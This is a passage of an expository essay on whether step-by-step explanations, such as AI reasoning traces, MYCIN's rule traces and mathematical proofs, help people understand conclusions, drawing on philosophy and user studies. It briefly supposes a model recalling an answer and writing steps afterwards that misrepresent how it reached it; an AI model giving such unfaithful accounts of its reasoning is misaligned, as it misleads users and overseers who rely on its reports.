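# Whether step-by-step explanations help people understand a model's conclusions

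## What it means to understand a conclusion from its steps

A step-by-step explanation reaches a conclusion through stated intermediate steps. Examples include mathematical proofs, worked answers in textbooks and the reasoning that AI models display beside their answers. A step is a part of the explanation that a reader can judge by itself, such as a sentence, a calculation or an inference. Builders of AI systems have offered steps to their users since the expert systems of the 1970s, usually promising that reading them will help people understand the conclusion better. Google, for instance, advises developers who get an unexpected response from its Gemini models to read a summary of the reasoning and see how the model "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion".

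Whether reading a model's steps helps people understand its conclusion is hard to settle, partly because people mean different things by understanding. A student may confirm every line of a proof and still be unable to explain its main idea. An engineer may be sure that a program's answer is right without knowing how the program got it.

### What a model writes before it answers

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each of which depends on the text before it. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. Models write traces because doing so improves their answers. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that a model answering in a single pass has nowhere to work through the problem and no chance to change its approach halfway. With a trace, the model can try an approach, check an intermediate result,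 abandon an approach that fails, and use all of that text when it writes the answer. OpenAI gives similar reasons and says a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) point out in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* that researchers introduced the various formats of written reasoning to improve models' performance, and still judge them mostly by whether the answers are accurate. People began using traces as explanations later. The fact that a text helps a model get an answer right is no evidence that it helps a person see why the answer is right.

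Many users never see the trace. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns the chain of thought alongside the answer. Anthropic never returns the raw text. A second model summarizes it, and on recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 the summary is hidden unless a developer requests it. OpenAI and Google also withhold the raw text and provide summaries on request. Developers then decide what to display, so a user may see the full trace, a summary trace (a shortened account in place of the full one), or only the answer. In some of these products, the developer can pass the trace back to the model in encrypted form, so the model keeps using reasoning that nobody outside the company can read.

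Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated steps reflect what actually determined the model's answer. Lim and colleagues do not treat traces as faithful records, because earlier experiments found explanations that did not match the factors behind the model's prediction. Readers of a summary are one step further removed, because they rely on one model's account of what another model wrote.

### Four things a reader can gain

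Anthropic illustrates its summaries with a short arithmetic problem. A user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The summary shows that dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves 0, so the answer is 21.

**Following each step** means seeing that what came before justifies it. Anyone who can do long division can follow these three steps but may still wonder why the last remainder before zero should be the number they wanted.

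**Grasping the argument** means seeing how the steps together establish the conclusion, well enough to summarise the argument, name its main idea and adapt it to a new case. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide what remains after taking 462 away from 1071 twice, so each division replaces the pair of numbers with a smaller pair that has the same common divisors. This is the main idea, though it does not appear among the steps. Someone who knows it can skip the arithmetic and grasp the argument without following each step, but they would miss a mistake in the second line.

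**Verifying the answer** means establishing that it is correct, and it may require neither of these. The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, because 1071 is 21 × 51, 462 is 21 × 22, and 51 and 22 have no common factor greater than 1. This check uses none of the model's steps. Verification can also be done without a human reader. Mathematicians write formal proofs so that a computer program can check every inference, and the program may confirm an argument that nobody has yet understood.

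**Knowing how the model reached the answer** depends on faithfulness. The pair 1071 and 462 is a common textbook example, so a model could in principle recall the answer and write out the divisions afterwards. A reader might then follow the steps, grasp the argument and verify the answer, but still have a false belief about how the model reached it. Conversely, a user who sees from a log that the model copied a figure from a web page knows where the answer came from but does not yet know whether it is true.

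John Greco, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), distinguishes the thing a person understands from the representation through which they understand it. A driver usually reads a fuel gauge to learn how much fuel is in the tank, and only occasionally studies the gauge itself. Similarly, a person who reads a trace to learn why 21 is the answer is using it to learn about numbers, while a person who wants to know what the model did is asking about the trace itself. An invented but sound derivation would still help the first person, but it would mislead the second about what the model did.

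### The sum of the odd numbers

The gap between following steps and grasping an argument is easiest to see in a proof where the steps leave nothing to complain about. Add up the odd numbers from 1 and the totals are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25: always a square. In symbols, the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is

1 + 3 + 5 + ... + (2*n* − 1) = *n*².

The standard proof uses induction. It shows that the formula holds for the first case, and that whenever it holds for one case, it holds for the next.

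1. For *n* = 1 the sum is 1, and 1² = 1.
2. Suppose the formula holds for some number *k*, so that 1 + 3 + ... + (2*k* − 1) = *k*².
3. The next odd number after 2*k* − 1 is 2*k* + 1.
4. Adding it to both sides gives 1 + 3 + ... + (2*k* − 1) + (2*k* + 1) = *k*² + 2*k* + 1.
5. The right-hand side equals (*k* + 1)², so the formula also holds for *k* + 1.
6. It holds for 1, therefore for 2, therefore for 3, and so on for every *n*.

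A reader who knows school algebra can check every line of the proof and may still have no idea what odd numbers have to do with squares. The proof is complete, but line 2 gives the formula without explaining where it came from, and the reader can follow the argument without knowing.

Now we can draw a square of cells, building it outwards from the top left corner. The digit in each cell is the number of its border.

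```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The first border is a single cell. Three cells wrap round it in an L to make a 2 × 2 square, five more make a 3 × 3 square, and seven more make a 4 × 4 square. Enlarging a square of side *k* takes *k* cells along one side, *k* along the other and one for the corner, which makes 2*k* + 1, the next odd number. Lines 3 to 5 of the proof contain the same fact, in a form that makes the square hard to see. But the picture stops at four borders, so the viewer has to see that the next L will fit at every size. For this reason, mathematicians tend to use such pictures as aids to a proof and keep the written proof for the record.

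A question can test one step or the whole argument. "Where does the *k*² on the right of line 4 come from?" tests one step, since a person could answer "line 2" with lines 5 and 6 covered up. "What is the sum if it starts at 3?" tests the whole argument. A person who has the picture in mind can see immediately that the corner cell is missing, so 3 + 5 + ... + (2*n* − 1) = *n*² − 1. A person who has only the six lines will find that line 1 now fails, since 3 is not a square, and may not know what to try next.

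Someone who has memorised the formula can still answer this question correctly by subtracting 1, without thinking about squares or borders. It helps to ask for the reason as well, or to change the case further, for example by asking for the sum of the even numbers 2 + 4 + ... + 2*n*. Each border then gains one cell, and the square becomes a rectangle of *n* by *n* + 1. Educational researchers who write tests of proof comprehension likewise ask about single lines and about the proof as a whole.

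### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding explains why a changed case makes a good test. Hills holds that understanding why something is so takes more than a true belief about the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of someone who accepts, on another person's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. This person has the right reason and the right conclusion, but may have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. They lack what Hills calls "cognitive control" of the relationship between the two. Cognitive control consists of the abilities to explain in one's own words why the conclusion holds, to draw the conclusion oneself on learning the reason, and to do the same in similar cases where the details have changed.

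For the odd numbers, understanding the conclusion means roughly that the reader can explain that each odd number is the border that turns one square into the next, work out the total from the size of the borders without the formula, and handle a sum that starts at 3. A student who has memorized the six lines could write them out in an exam without being able to do any of these things.

Emily Sullivan objects that the abilities on Hills's list give no reason to think understanding is more than knowledge, because ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. For example, to know that a traffic light is red, a person must be able to tell colours apart, so that they would have noticed if the light had been green.

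A defender of Hills can reply that the driver uses eyesight to learn a fact about the light, whereas a reader who comes to understand the sum of odd numbers gains a new ability. The reader can now deal with sums they have not met, and without that ability we would not say that they understood. The reply seems sound, though one could still argue that the new ability is only more knowledge. Paulina Sliwa holds a view of this kind, that understanding why is having enough knowledge why. Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, argues against Sliwa that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The outcome matters little for designing a test, because Sullivan accepts that people who understand have these abilities and disputes only what sort of ability they are.

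Other accounts would suggest other tests. Michael Strevens (2024) agrees that one must grasp a correct explanation, not just have it, but takes grasp to be roughly the ability to recognise instances of the properties the explanation mentions. In a test based on this account, people might be shown several shapes and asked which could be the next border.

Hills's view also gives a reason to doubt that steps can simply pass on understanding. One person can tell another the time of a train, but people can rarely pass on an ability by stating something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think this is too strict, because when a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", everyone understands at once. They understand because they already know that traffic delays journeys. If that is right, the same steps may give understanding to a reader with the right background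 and leave another with only a list of true statements.

### What studies measure

Researchers cannot observe any of the four gains directly, and the measures they use differ a good deal in what they can reveal.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions | Following a step, or grasping the argument, depending on the question | That the answer is correct; how the model reached it |
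| Task score: how often participants end up right | Verification, if the model is sometimes wrong | That participants followed or grasped anything; how the model reached its answer |
| Error localisation: pointing to the step that contains the mistake | Following steps closely enough to reject a bad one | Grasp of the whole; how the model reached its answer |
| Confidence against accuracy | Whether people know when they have judged correctly | Any of the four gains by itself |
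| Ratings of clarity and trust | How the explanation struck the reader | Any of the four gains |

A task score depends heavily on the choice of problems. In the user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant saw eight problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and the model got half of them wrong. Someone who accepted every answer would be right only four times. Because the model was sometimes wrong, the study could detect overreliance, which is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Participants might also score well because they already know an answer, rather than because the explanation helped. In this study, those who said they knew an answer immediately had to give their own before they saw the model's.

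Scores can't show whether explanations help if the problems are too easy. *ReTrace* (2025) compared a raw trace with two interactive diagrams of the reasoning, using questions that were simple to check. Participants judged correctness accurately in 17 of 18 cases with the raw trace, 16 of 18 with one diagram and 17 of 18 with the other, so there was little room for a diagram to improve on the raw trace.

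Error localisation comes closer to what a careful reader does. Lim and colleagues planted a single error in otherwise correct traces and asked participants to point to the faulty step, then choose the type of error from a list. The list included types that the researchers had never planted, which helps to distinguish readers who found the mistake from those who were merely suspicious. Still, a person can catch a bad step without understanding the argument. If line 3 of the odd-numbers proof gave the next odd number as 2*k* + 3, anyone who tried *k* = 1 would see the mistake, even without understanding how the square comes into the proof. Lim and colleagues therefore also asked which step was the key one, where the reasoning changed direction and which steps supported another. These questions come closer to testing whether the reader understands the argument as a whole, but none tests whether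 the reader can apply it to a new case.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A person who reports 80% confidence in each of ten answers and gets eight right is well calibrated on those ten. A person who reports 50% confidence in each and gets five right is equally well calibrated, so calibration can't replace a measure of accuracy. Calibration matters because readers who can tell when they don't understand something know when to look for another check.

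Ratings are the easiest measure to collect and the weakest evidence of understanding. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that feeling one understands is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. One participant in *ReTrace* felt most certain of having understood correctly when using a diagram, but participants as a group did exactly as well with the raw text as with that diagram. Trust is no more reliable. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) introduced omissions, contradictions and invented details into models' reasoning about moral scenarios. Among 800 participants, they found that trust often accompanied agreement with the outcome, regardless of the flaws in the reasoning.

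Some researchers measure agreement with the model instead of asking about trust. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a relevant piece of information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of final decisions when they saw no reasoning and in 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. The reasoning influenced their decisions, but agreement rates don't measure whether it made those decisions more accurate.

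None of the five measures tests whether readers know how the model reached its answer. Participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* answered yes or no when asked whether the reasoning had helped them understand this, but a yes shows only that they thought it had. To test that impression, researchers would need independent evidence of what determined the answer, for instance from changing part of the input and seeing whether the answer changes, and would then need to compare that evidence with what readers believe.

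## MYCIN: an expert system that showed the rules it used

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. The program kept a record of the rules it used and built its explanations from that record. The record made it easy to get independent evidence of what determined an answer, which is hard to get for a language model.

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies knowledge collected from human specialists. It asked the doctor about the patient and the laboratory results, worked out which organisms were likely, and recommended drugs. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review that one of MYCIN's researchers co-wrote, reports that many doctors at the time prescribed antibiotics that act on a wide range of bacteria without first making a diagnosis, and that specialists feared this would produce resistant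 strains. The review also cites a ranking in which doctors put explaining decisions first among fifteen abilities that a system like MYCIN might have, and never making a wrong diagnosis fourteenth.

### Moving up and down the chain

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, most of them with a number up to 1 for the strength of the conclusion. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, by looking for rules that could settle it. The conditions of those rules became new goals, and when no rule could settle a goal, MYCIN asked the doctor.

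Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Two rules lead to the question. In simplified form they are:

- **Rule 037.** If the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a staining test), is rod-shaped, can grow with or without oxygen, and was not caught in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.
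- **Rule 003.** If the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood, and the organism responds to air in the same way as a known member of its family, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is that member.

```
Which organism is it?
  Rule 003 needs its family
    Which family is it in?
      Rule 037 needs to know where the patient caught it
        Did the patient catch it in hospital?   (no rule: ask the doctor)
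```

Instead of answering, the doctor can type WHY. MYCIN then prints Rule 037, listing the three conditions it has already established separately from the one it is asking about. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up the chain and prints Rule 003, because the family matters only for identifying the organism.

The doctor can move down the chain by typing HOW and the number of a condition. For the oxygen condition, MYCIN reports that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 that the organism can grow with or without oxygen and 0.2 that it grows only without oxygen. For the staining result, it responds with "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered earlier.

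The researchers built every rule from a library of 60 standard parts, each with a template for turning it into English, so MYCIN could print any rule it had just used. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) contrasts this method with explanations written in advance, which a programmer can leave unchanged while changing the code they describe. The rules MYCIN printed were therefore guaranteed to match the ones it had used, though the researchers wrote by hand the parts that explained how the program chose and tried rules. If a reader followed the steps and still didn't understand the conclusion, the reason could not be that the program had used other rules.

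### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who had worked on the explanations, ran into this trouble when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He expected the engineering to be simple, since experts had supplied the rules and MYCIN could already explain how it used them, and was surprised by how little the explanations could do for a student. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), a version of his *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), Clancey argues that the experts had relied on three kinds of knowledge that the rules did not record: the reasons for each rule, the structure of the medical knowledge, and the strategy that ordered the rules. He based this on a close study of the rules and his experience of building the tutor, and did not measure how much students learned.

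Clancey's example of a missing reason is a rule about a common antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975, three months after he joined the project, on why this rule was so difficult to understand. The rule is easy to apply to a six-year-old, but nothing in MYCIN connects the child's age with the drug. The reason for the rule is that tetracycline is deposited in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth.

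A doctor who knows this can also see when to break the rule. If the infection may kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, curing it matters more than avoiding black teeth. A student who has only the rule can't tell when to break it, and so would fail the kind of test that Hills's account suggests, in which the details of the case change.

Another MYCIN rule, quoted by Mueller and colleagues, treated living in California's San Joaquin Valley as a sign that an infection might be fungal. Some years later, freak winds carried a fungus from the valley to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it caused meningitis in people who had not been to the valley. Clancey points out that someone who knew people catch the disease through contact with the organism could explain these cases, but no one could explain them from MYCIN's rules alone.

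Adding more steps to MYCIN's explanations would have been difficult and might not have helped. Clancey found that doctors often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. There is also no natural place to stop, since a full account of the tetracycline rule would soon have to cover chemical bonding. He suggests that an explanation satisfies readers when it reaches something they already understand, often a more general idea rather than a finer detail. For example, MYCIN had a rule that took a low white blood cell count as evidence for certain bacteria. A teacher can explain this by saying that the patient's defences are down, so organisms that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. This is much less detailed than an account of the immune system, but more useful for most students.

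If Clancey is right, whether the steps are enough depends on the reader. MYCIN's developers expected its users to be doctors who would recognise the associations in the rules, and a specialist in infections might well read the tetracycline rule and supply the reason for it. Students could not, which is why the missing reasons became apparent in a teaching program.

The second omission, structure, is harder to notice, because the rules looked so uniform. One of them lists five conditions for suspecting two particular bacteria:

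1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

Only the fifth condition is medical evidence for these bacteria. The first three determine when the rule is relevant, and they also make MYCIN settle those matters first. The age condition is there because the rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics, so the program doesn't need to ask about alcoholism when the patient is a child. A reader who sees five conditions in the same format could reasonably think that being over 17 makes these bacteria more likely. MYCIN could not correct this misreading because its knowledge base did not record how one condition related to another. It did not even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

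The numbers could mislead in a similar way. In many rules, the experts had based the number on both how likely an organism was and how important it was to consider that organism when choosing a treatment, so a reader could mistake a 0.4 beside an organism for a simple probability.

MYCIN had a sensible overall plan. It asked whether there was an infection, then whether it was meningitis, then whether the meningitis was bacterial, and only then which bacteria to treat. The plan was implicit in the order of the rules' conditions, so MYCIN could follow it but not state it. Below that level there was no plan. In one consultation, MYCIN asked in turn about brain surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital and an inflamed throat. It tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order somebody had typed them in, so a student looking for medical reasoning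 behind the sequence would find none.

Researchers came to distinguish three types of explanation, which answer different questions. Another of MYCIN's rules, about patients taking steroids, can illustrate all three.

| Type | What it explains | For the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Which steps led to the conclusion | The patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is circumstantial and the patient takes steroids, so *E. coli* is a possible cause (0.4) |
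| Justification | Why a step is correct | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |
| Strategy | Why the program takes this step now | Before settling on a cause, look for anything that widens the range of possible causes |

A justification of this kind would help a student understand the argument, but it would not describe what MYCIN did, because the immune system played no part in MYCIN's calculation. Clancey later regarded such justifications as accounts written after the fact, which help people see why somebody wrote a rule but do not prove the rule correct. They can be false and still useful. Medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by telling themselves that bacteria eat glucose, an explanation that biologists have since discredited.

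### Programs built to be explained

Adding stored text to MYCIN that justified every rule and summarized the strategy would have made its explanations fuller, but would not have guaranteed that they matched the program. Clancey and William Swartout, who worked on a heart-drug advisor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each changed his program instead.

Clancey reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which keeps the strategy separate from the medical facts. It has general instructions, such as to pursue the unusual causes of a disorder after the common ones, and a separate classification that lists the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. When the program considers these causes, it asks whether the patient's defences are weakened before it asks about particular blood counts, much as a doctor would start with the broader question. Because the program now follows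 a sensible strategy, it can explain that strategy faithfully. The explanation can also be general. Hasling's *Abstract Explanations of Strategy in a Diagnostic Consultation System* distinguishes explaining the plan for the current patient from stating a principle that also applies to other cases, and the general principle is more useful for teaching. Some layouts of a language model's reasoning now also put the plan first. To build NEOMYCIN, Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote the original rules to recover what each condition was for.

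Swartout focused on justification. His test case, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, set doses of digitalis, which strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. In informal trials in 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. The program could answer questions about its methods, but it couldn't explain to one user why it was temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to say that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

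The program's trace did little to answer such questions. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, it showed the program adding the condition to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The trace was accurate, but most of it was bookkeeping that a doctor would do without thinking, and it never made clear that the dose would go down. It also left out the reason for the reduction, because the program could run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

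Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, writes the advisory program itself. He gave it principles of treatment and facts about the field, for instance that high blood calcium makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely in patients on digitalis. XPLAIN breaks a general goal into smaller ones until it has working code, and records the facts and principles it used. When a doctor asks why the program requests the calcium level, XPLAIN looks up how it produced that part of the code. Because it derived the code from the recorded reasons, they are faithful in a way that an explanation added later would not be. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the old advisor, but not all of it, and set aside several difficult problems in getting computers to write programs.

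### Which explanations changed auditors' minds

We can learn little from MYCIN's hospital record about whether its explanations worked. It never came into routine use, but Mueller and colleagues give practical reasons: the wards had no computer terminals, staff would have had to enter all the patient data by hand, and a consultation took twenty minutes.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared the three types of explanation in a laboratory study with twenty practising auditors. According to Mueller and colleagues, all had more than six years' experience. The auditors read a simulated expert system's conclusions about the accounts of an invented medical products company. The researchers wrote the text themselves. After a practice case that showed all three types, participants could choose to see a trace, a justification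 or a strategy explanation for each conclusion. They rated how strongly they believed each of six conclusions before and after seeing an explanation.

Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable, and justifications changed beliefs the most. Participants preferred traces and justifications to strategy explanations and spent more time on them. That fits Clancey's diagnosis fairly well, since experienced auditors presumably have their own strategy and mainly want to know whether a particular inference is sound. They might have chosen differently as students. Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006) note in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* that expertise affects which explanations people select, and they consider the use of simulated systems a limitation of earlier research.

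Ye and Johnson, however, measured acceptance. An auditor might have believed a conclusion more strongly because the justification made the inference clear, or because it sounded like something a competent colleague would write. The ratings don't show which, or whether the stronger belief was warranted, and Ye and Johnson describe auditing as a field where judgments are hard to verify. To measure understanding, they could have altered a figure in the company's accounts and asked the auditors which of the six conclusions still held.

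## Students reading mathematical proofs

Unlike Ye and Johnson, researchers in mathematics education often test understanding. They give students a proof and then ask questions that the students should be able to answer only if they understood it. Some questions concern a single line and others the whole proof, so the answers can show whether students who followed the steps also grasped the argument.

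### Checking every link

In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he wrote in the 1620s, René Descartes described the difference between following each step of an argument and understanding the whole. Suppose that someone works out how a quantity A relates to B, then how B relates to C, C to D, and D to E. They may make no mistake and still not see how A relates to E, because they no longer have the first links in mind when they reach the last. To remedy this, Descartes would run through the chain repeatedly, faster each time, until he hardly needed his memory and seemed to see the whole chain at once.

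In *Science and Method* (1908), the mathematician Henri Poincaré says that most people who want to understand a proof want more than to check that each inference is correct. They also want to know why the inferences "are linked together in one order rather than in another", and they do not think they have understood the proof while the order seems arbitrary. Going through the inferences faster would not help these readers, who may remember each one and still not know what it is for. Avigad (2026), who quotes Poincaré's passage in *Mathematical Understanding*, adds that mathematicians too quite often feel they have checked a proof line by line without fully understanding it.

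Descartes's difficulty should get worse as a proof gets longer. Poincaré's can arise in a proof of nine lines.

### Seven kinds of question about one proof

*An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) sets out seven kinds of question a teacher can ask about a proof. It illustrates them with a short proof about prime numbers, which several later experiments also used.

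Every odd number leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. In the proof, a number is *monadic* if the remainder is 1 (5, 9, 13) and *triadic* if it is 3 (3, 7, 11, 15). The theorem is that there are infinitely many triadic primes.

1. Multiplying two monadic numbers gives a monadic number: (4*j* + 1)(4*k* + 1) = 4(4*jk* + *j* + *k*) + 1.
2. So the product of any number of monadic numbers is monadic.
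3. Suppose that there are only finitely many triadic primes: *p*₁ = 3, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ.
4. Let *M* = 4*p*₂*p*₃...*p*ₙ + 3.
5. Dividing *M* by any of *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ leaves a remainder of 3. The prime 3 does not divide *M* either, because it does not divide 4*p*₂*p*₃...*p*ₙ.
6. So no triadic prime divides *M*.
7. Since *M* is odd, 2 does not divide it.
8. So all the prime factors of *M* are monadic, and by line 2 *M* is monadic.
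9. But line 4 makes *M* triadic, which is a contradiction.

A reader can confirm lines 1 to 4 without knowing why the proof starts by multiplying monadic numbers, or why *M* leaves 3 out of the product and adds it at the end. In the table below, the first three kinds of question are about single statements and the links between them, and the other four are about the whole proof.

| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
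|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What is a triadic number? | One that leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4 |
| Justification | Why does 3 not divide *M*? | It would also have to divide 4*p*₂*p*₃...*p*ₙ, and it does not |
| Logical structure | Does line 6 depend on line 2? | No |
| Summary | What is the main idea? | If the list of triadic primes were complete, we could build a triadic number with no triadic prime factor, which is impossible |
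| Modules | Why does the proof include lines 1 and 2? | Line 8 needs them to show that *M* is monadic |
| Transfer | What should *M* be in a proof about primes of the form 6*k* + 5? | 6*p*₂*p*₃...*p*ₙ + 5, leaving the prime 5 out of the product |
| Worked illustration | What would *M* be if 3, 7, 11 and 19 were the only triadic primes? | 4 × 7 × 11 × 19 + 3 = 5855 |

Mathematics students get some of these questions wrong. The University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) describes a multiple-choice version for a third-year course, on which students averaged around 75%.

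Some of the questions about the whole proof are easier than they look. A student can find 5855 by substituting into line 4 and answer the transfer question by changing every 4 to a 6 and every 3 to a 5. Mejía-Ramos and colleagues noticed the second shortcut and suggest asking the student to justify the choice of *M* or explain why a bad choice fails. For example, if the product included 3, then 3 would divide *M* and line 5 would be false.

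A harder question is why the same method can't prove that there are infinitely many monadic primes. The product of two triadic numbers is monadic (3 × 7 = 21), so a monadic *M* could have only triadic factors without causing a contradiction. A student who can explain this understands the purpose of lines 1 and 2.

### Teaching students to explain each line

Changing how students read can help them with such questions. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) taught undergraduates to explain each line to themselves in terms of earlier lines or things they already knew. The training slides use a proof that writes 3.14 as 314/100 to show that it is rational. A student could explain this line by saying that 314 and 100 will do because they are whole numbers whose ratio is 3.14, and that 628 and 200 would also have worked. Saying "I understand"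 or repeating the line in other words does not count as an explanation.

In the first experiment, 76 mathematics students at Loughborough University spent about twenty minutes on either this training or a passage about the history of right-angled triangles. They then read the proof about triadic primes and went through it again, commenting aloud on each line. The test had fourteen questions, two of each kind in the model, and students could look at the proof while they answered. The trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28 and the others 14.2. The four-point difference is nearly one standard deviation, so the average trained student probably did better than about five in six of the untrained students. Time spent on the proof, which the analysis took into account, did not explain the difference.

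The students' comments suggest how the training helped. Trained students gave an average of 11.5 explanations, compared with 5.8 in the other group. They made about twice as many comments that used a definition or theorem the proof didn't state, and more comments about how a line served the goal of the proof. They commented less often on whether they understood a line.

A second experiment tracked the eye movements of students reading silently. After training, students looked back and forth between lines more, as mathematicians do, and scored 7.56 out of 10, compared with 5.56.

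The gain from self-explanation training lasted at least twenty days. First-year students in an ordinary calculus lecture spent fifteen minutes on a booklet about either self-explanation or time management, then answered questions on a short proof about even numbers. In another lecture twenty days later, they answered questions on the triadic primes proof, which was new to them, so they could not have been relying on what they remembered of the first proof. Among the 107 students who attended both lectures, those with the self-explanation booklet scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on the first proof and 0.35 higher on the second. The effect was much smaller than in the laboratory.

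Hodds and colleagues reported only total scores, so their experiments don't show whether training improved answers about steps, the whole proof, or both. They added the scores together because their analysis found a single underlying factor, which means roughly that students who did well on one kind of question did well on the others. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, also argues that proof comprehension in the early undergraduate years has a single dimension.

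Following the steps of a proof and grasping its argument can be different skills even if students who do well on questions about one tend to do well on questions about the other. Good students may do well on both because they read carefully or know more mathematics, while a change to the proof itself could still help with only one. Researchers can find out only by changing the proof and reporting results for the two kinds of question separately.

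### Adding a commentary

Lara Alcock, one of the researchers on the self-explanation study, had earlier tried to improve the proofs instead. She designed e-Proofs, in which a student clicks through a proof on screen while boxes, arrows and greyed-out text direct attention to the relevant parts. Each part comes with a short recorded explanation that the student can replay. The recordings covered both single justifications and the overall structure, much as a lecturer's spoken comments do. The 38 students surveyed on one course liked e-Proofs, giving them an average rating of 25.5 out of 32.

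Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017), in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, then tested whether e-Proofs helped. Of 49 students, 21 studied an e-Proof of a calculus theorem, which included commentary, for fifteen minutes, and 28 studied the same proof on paper. The two groups had similar total scores on a test straight afterwards, which combined questions about steps with questions about the whole proof. When they took the same test two weeks later, the e-Proof group had lost 2.8 points out of 18 and the paper group 1.3.

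To find out why, Roy and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 34 other students reading four proofs. Longer eye pauses usually mean that a reader is working harder. The average pause was about 301 milliseconds for ordinary text and 300 for an e-Proof with the recording playing, but 287 for an e-Proof with the recording off. The researchers suggest that students relied on the recordings and made less effort to work out the connections for themselves.

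This is plausible, though students might also pause less on a line they have just heard explained because the explanation made it easier to read. The study of eye movements did not include a delayed test, so it can't show that the shorter pauses caused the forgetting. Still, the two studies give clear reason for caution about ratings. Students who enjoyed the extra explanations were probably right that these made the proof easier to get through, but the explanations did not make it easier to remember.

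### Putting the main idea first

In 1983 the mathematician Uri Leron proposed the structured proof, a layout that seems to address Poincaré's complaint. The top level gives the main idea, and each level below fills in details of the one above. Between levels, a short passage can explain where a step came from.

For the triadic primes, the top level gives the plan, which is to construct a number *M* that has a triadic prime factor but is not divisible by any prime on the list. The passage below it covers the search for *M*. The natural first try is 4*p*₁*p*₂...*p*ₙ + 1, but this is monadic, so it need not have a triadic factor. Adding 3 instead of 1 makes the number triadic, but now 3 divides it. Leaving 3 out of the product solves the problem. Lines 1 and 2 of the ordinary proof come last, as a detail that turned out to be necessary.

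Leron said that he knew of no way to prove or disprove the merits of his method. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, tested it online with 300 mathematics students from leading American departments. Each student read one of two proofs, in either the ordinary or the top-down layout, and answered questions without going back to it. The second proof used calculus to show that *x*³ + 5*x* = 3*x*² + sin *x* has no solution except 0. The percentages of correct answers were:

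| Question | Calculus proof: ordinary | Calculus proof: top-down | Primes proof: ordinary | Primes proof: top-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better summary | 63 | 76 | 67 | 74 |
| Justifying a claim | 85 | 84 | 54 | 40 |
| Transfer to another problem | 61 | 53 | 45 | 38 |
| Applying the ideas to a diagram or example | 69 | 78 | 91 | 63 |

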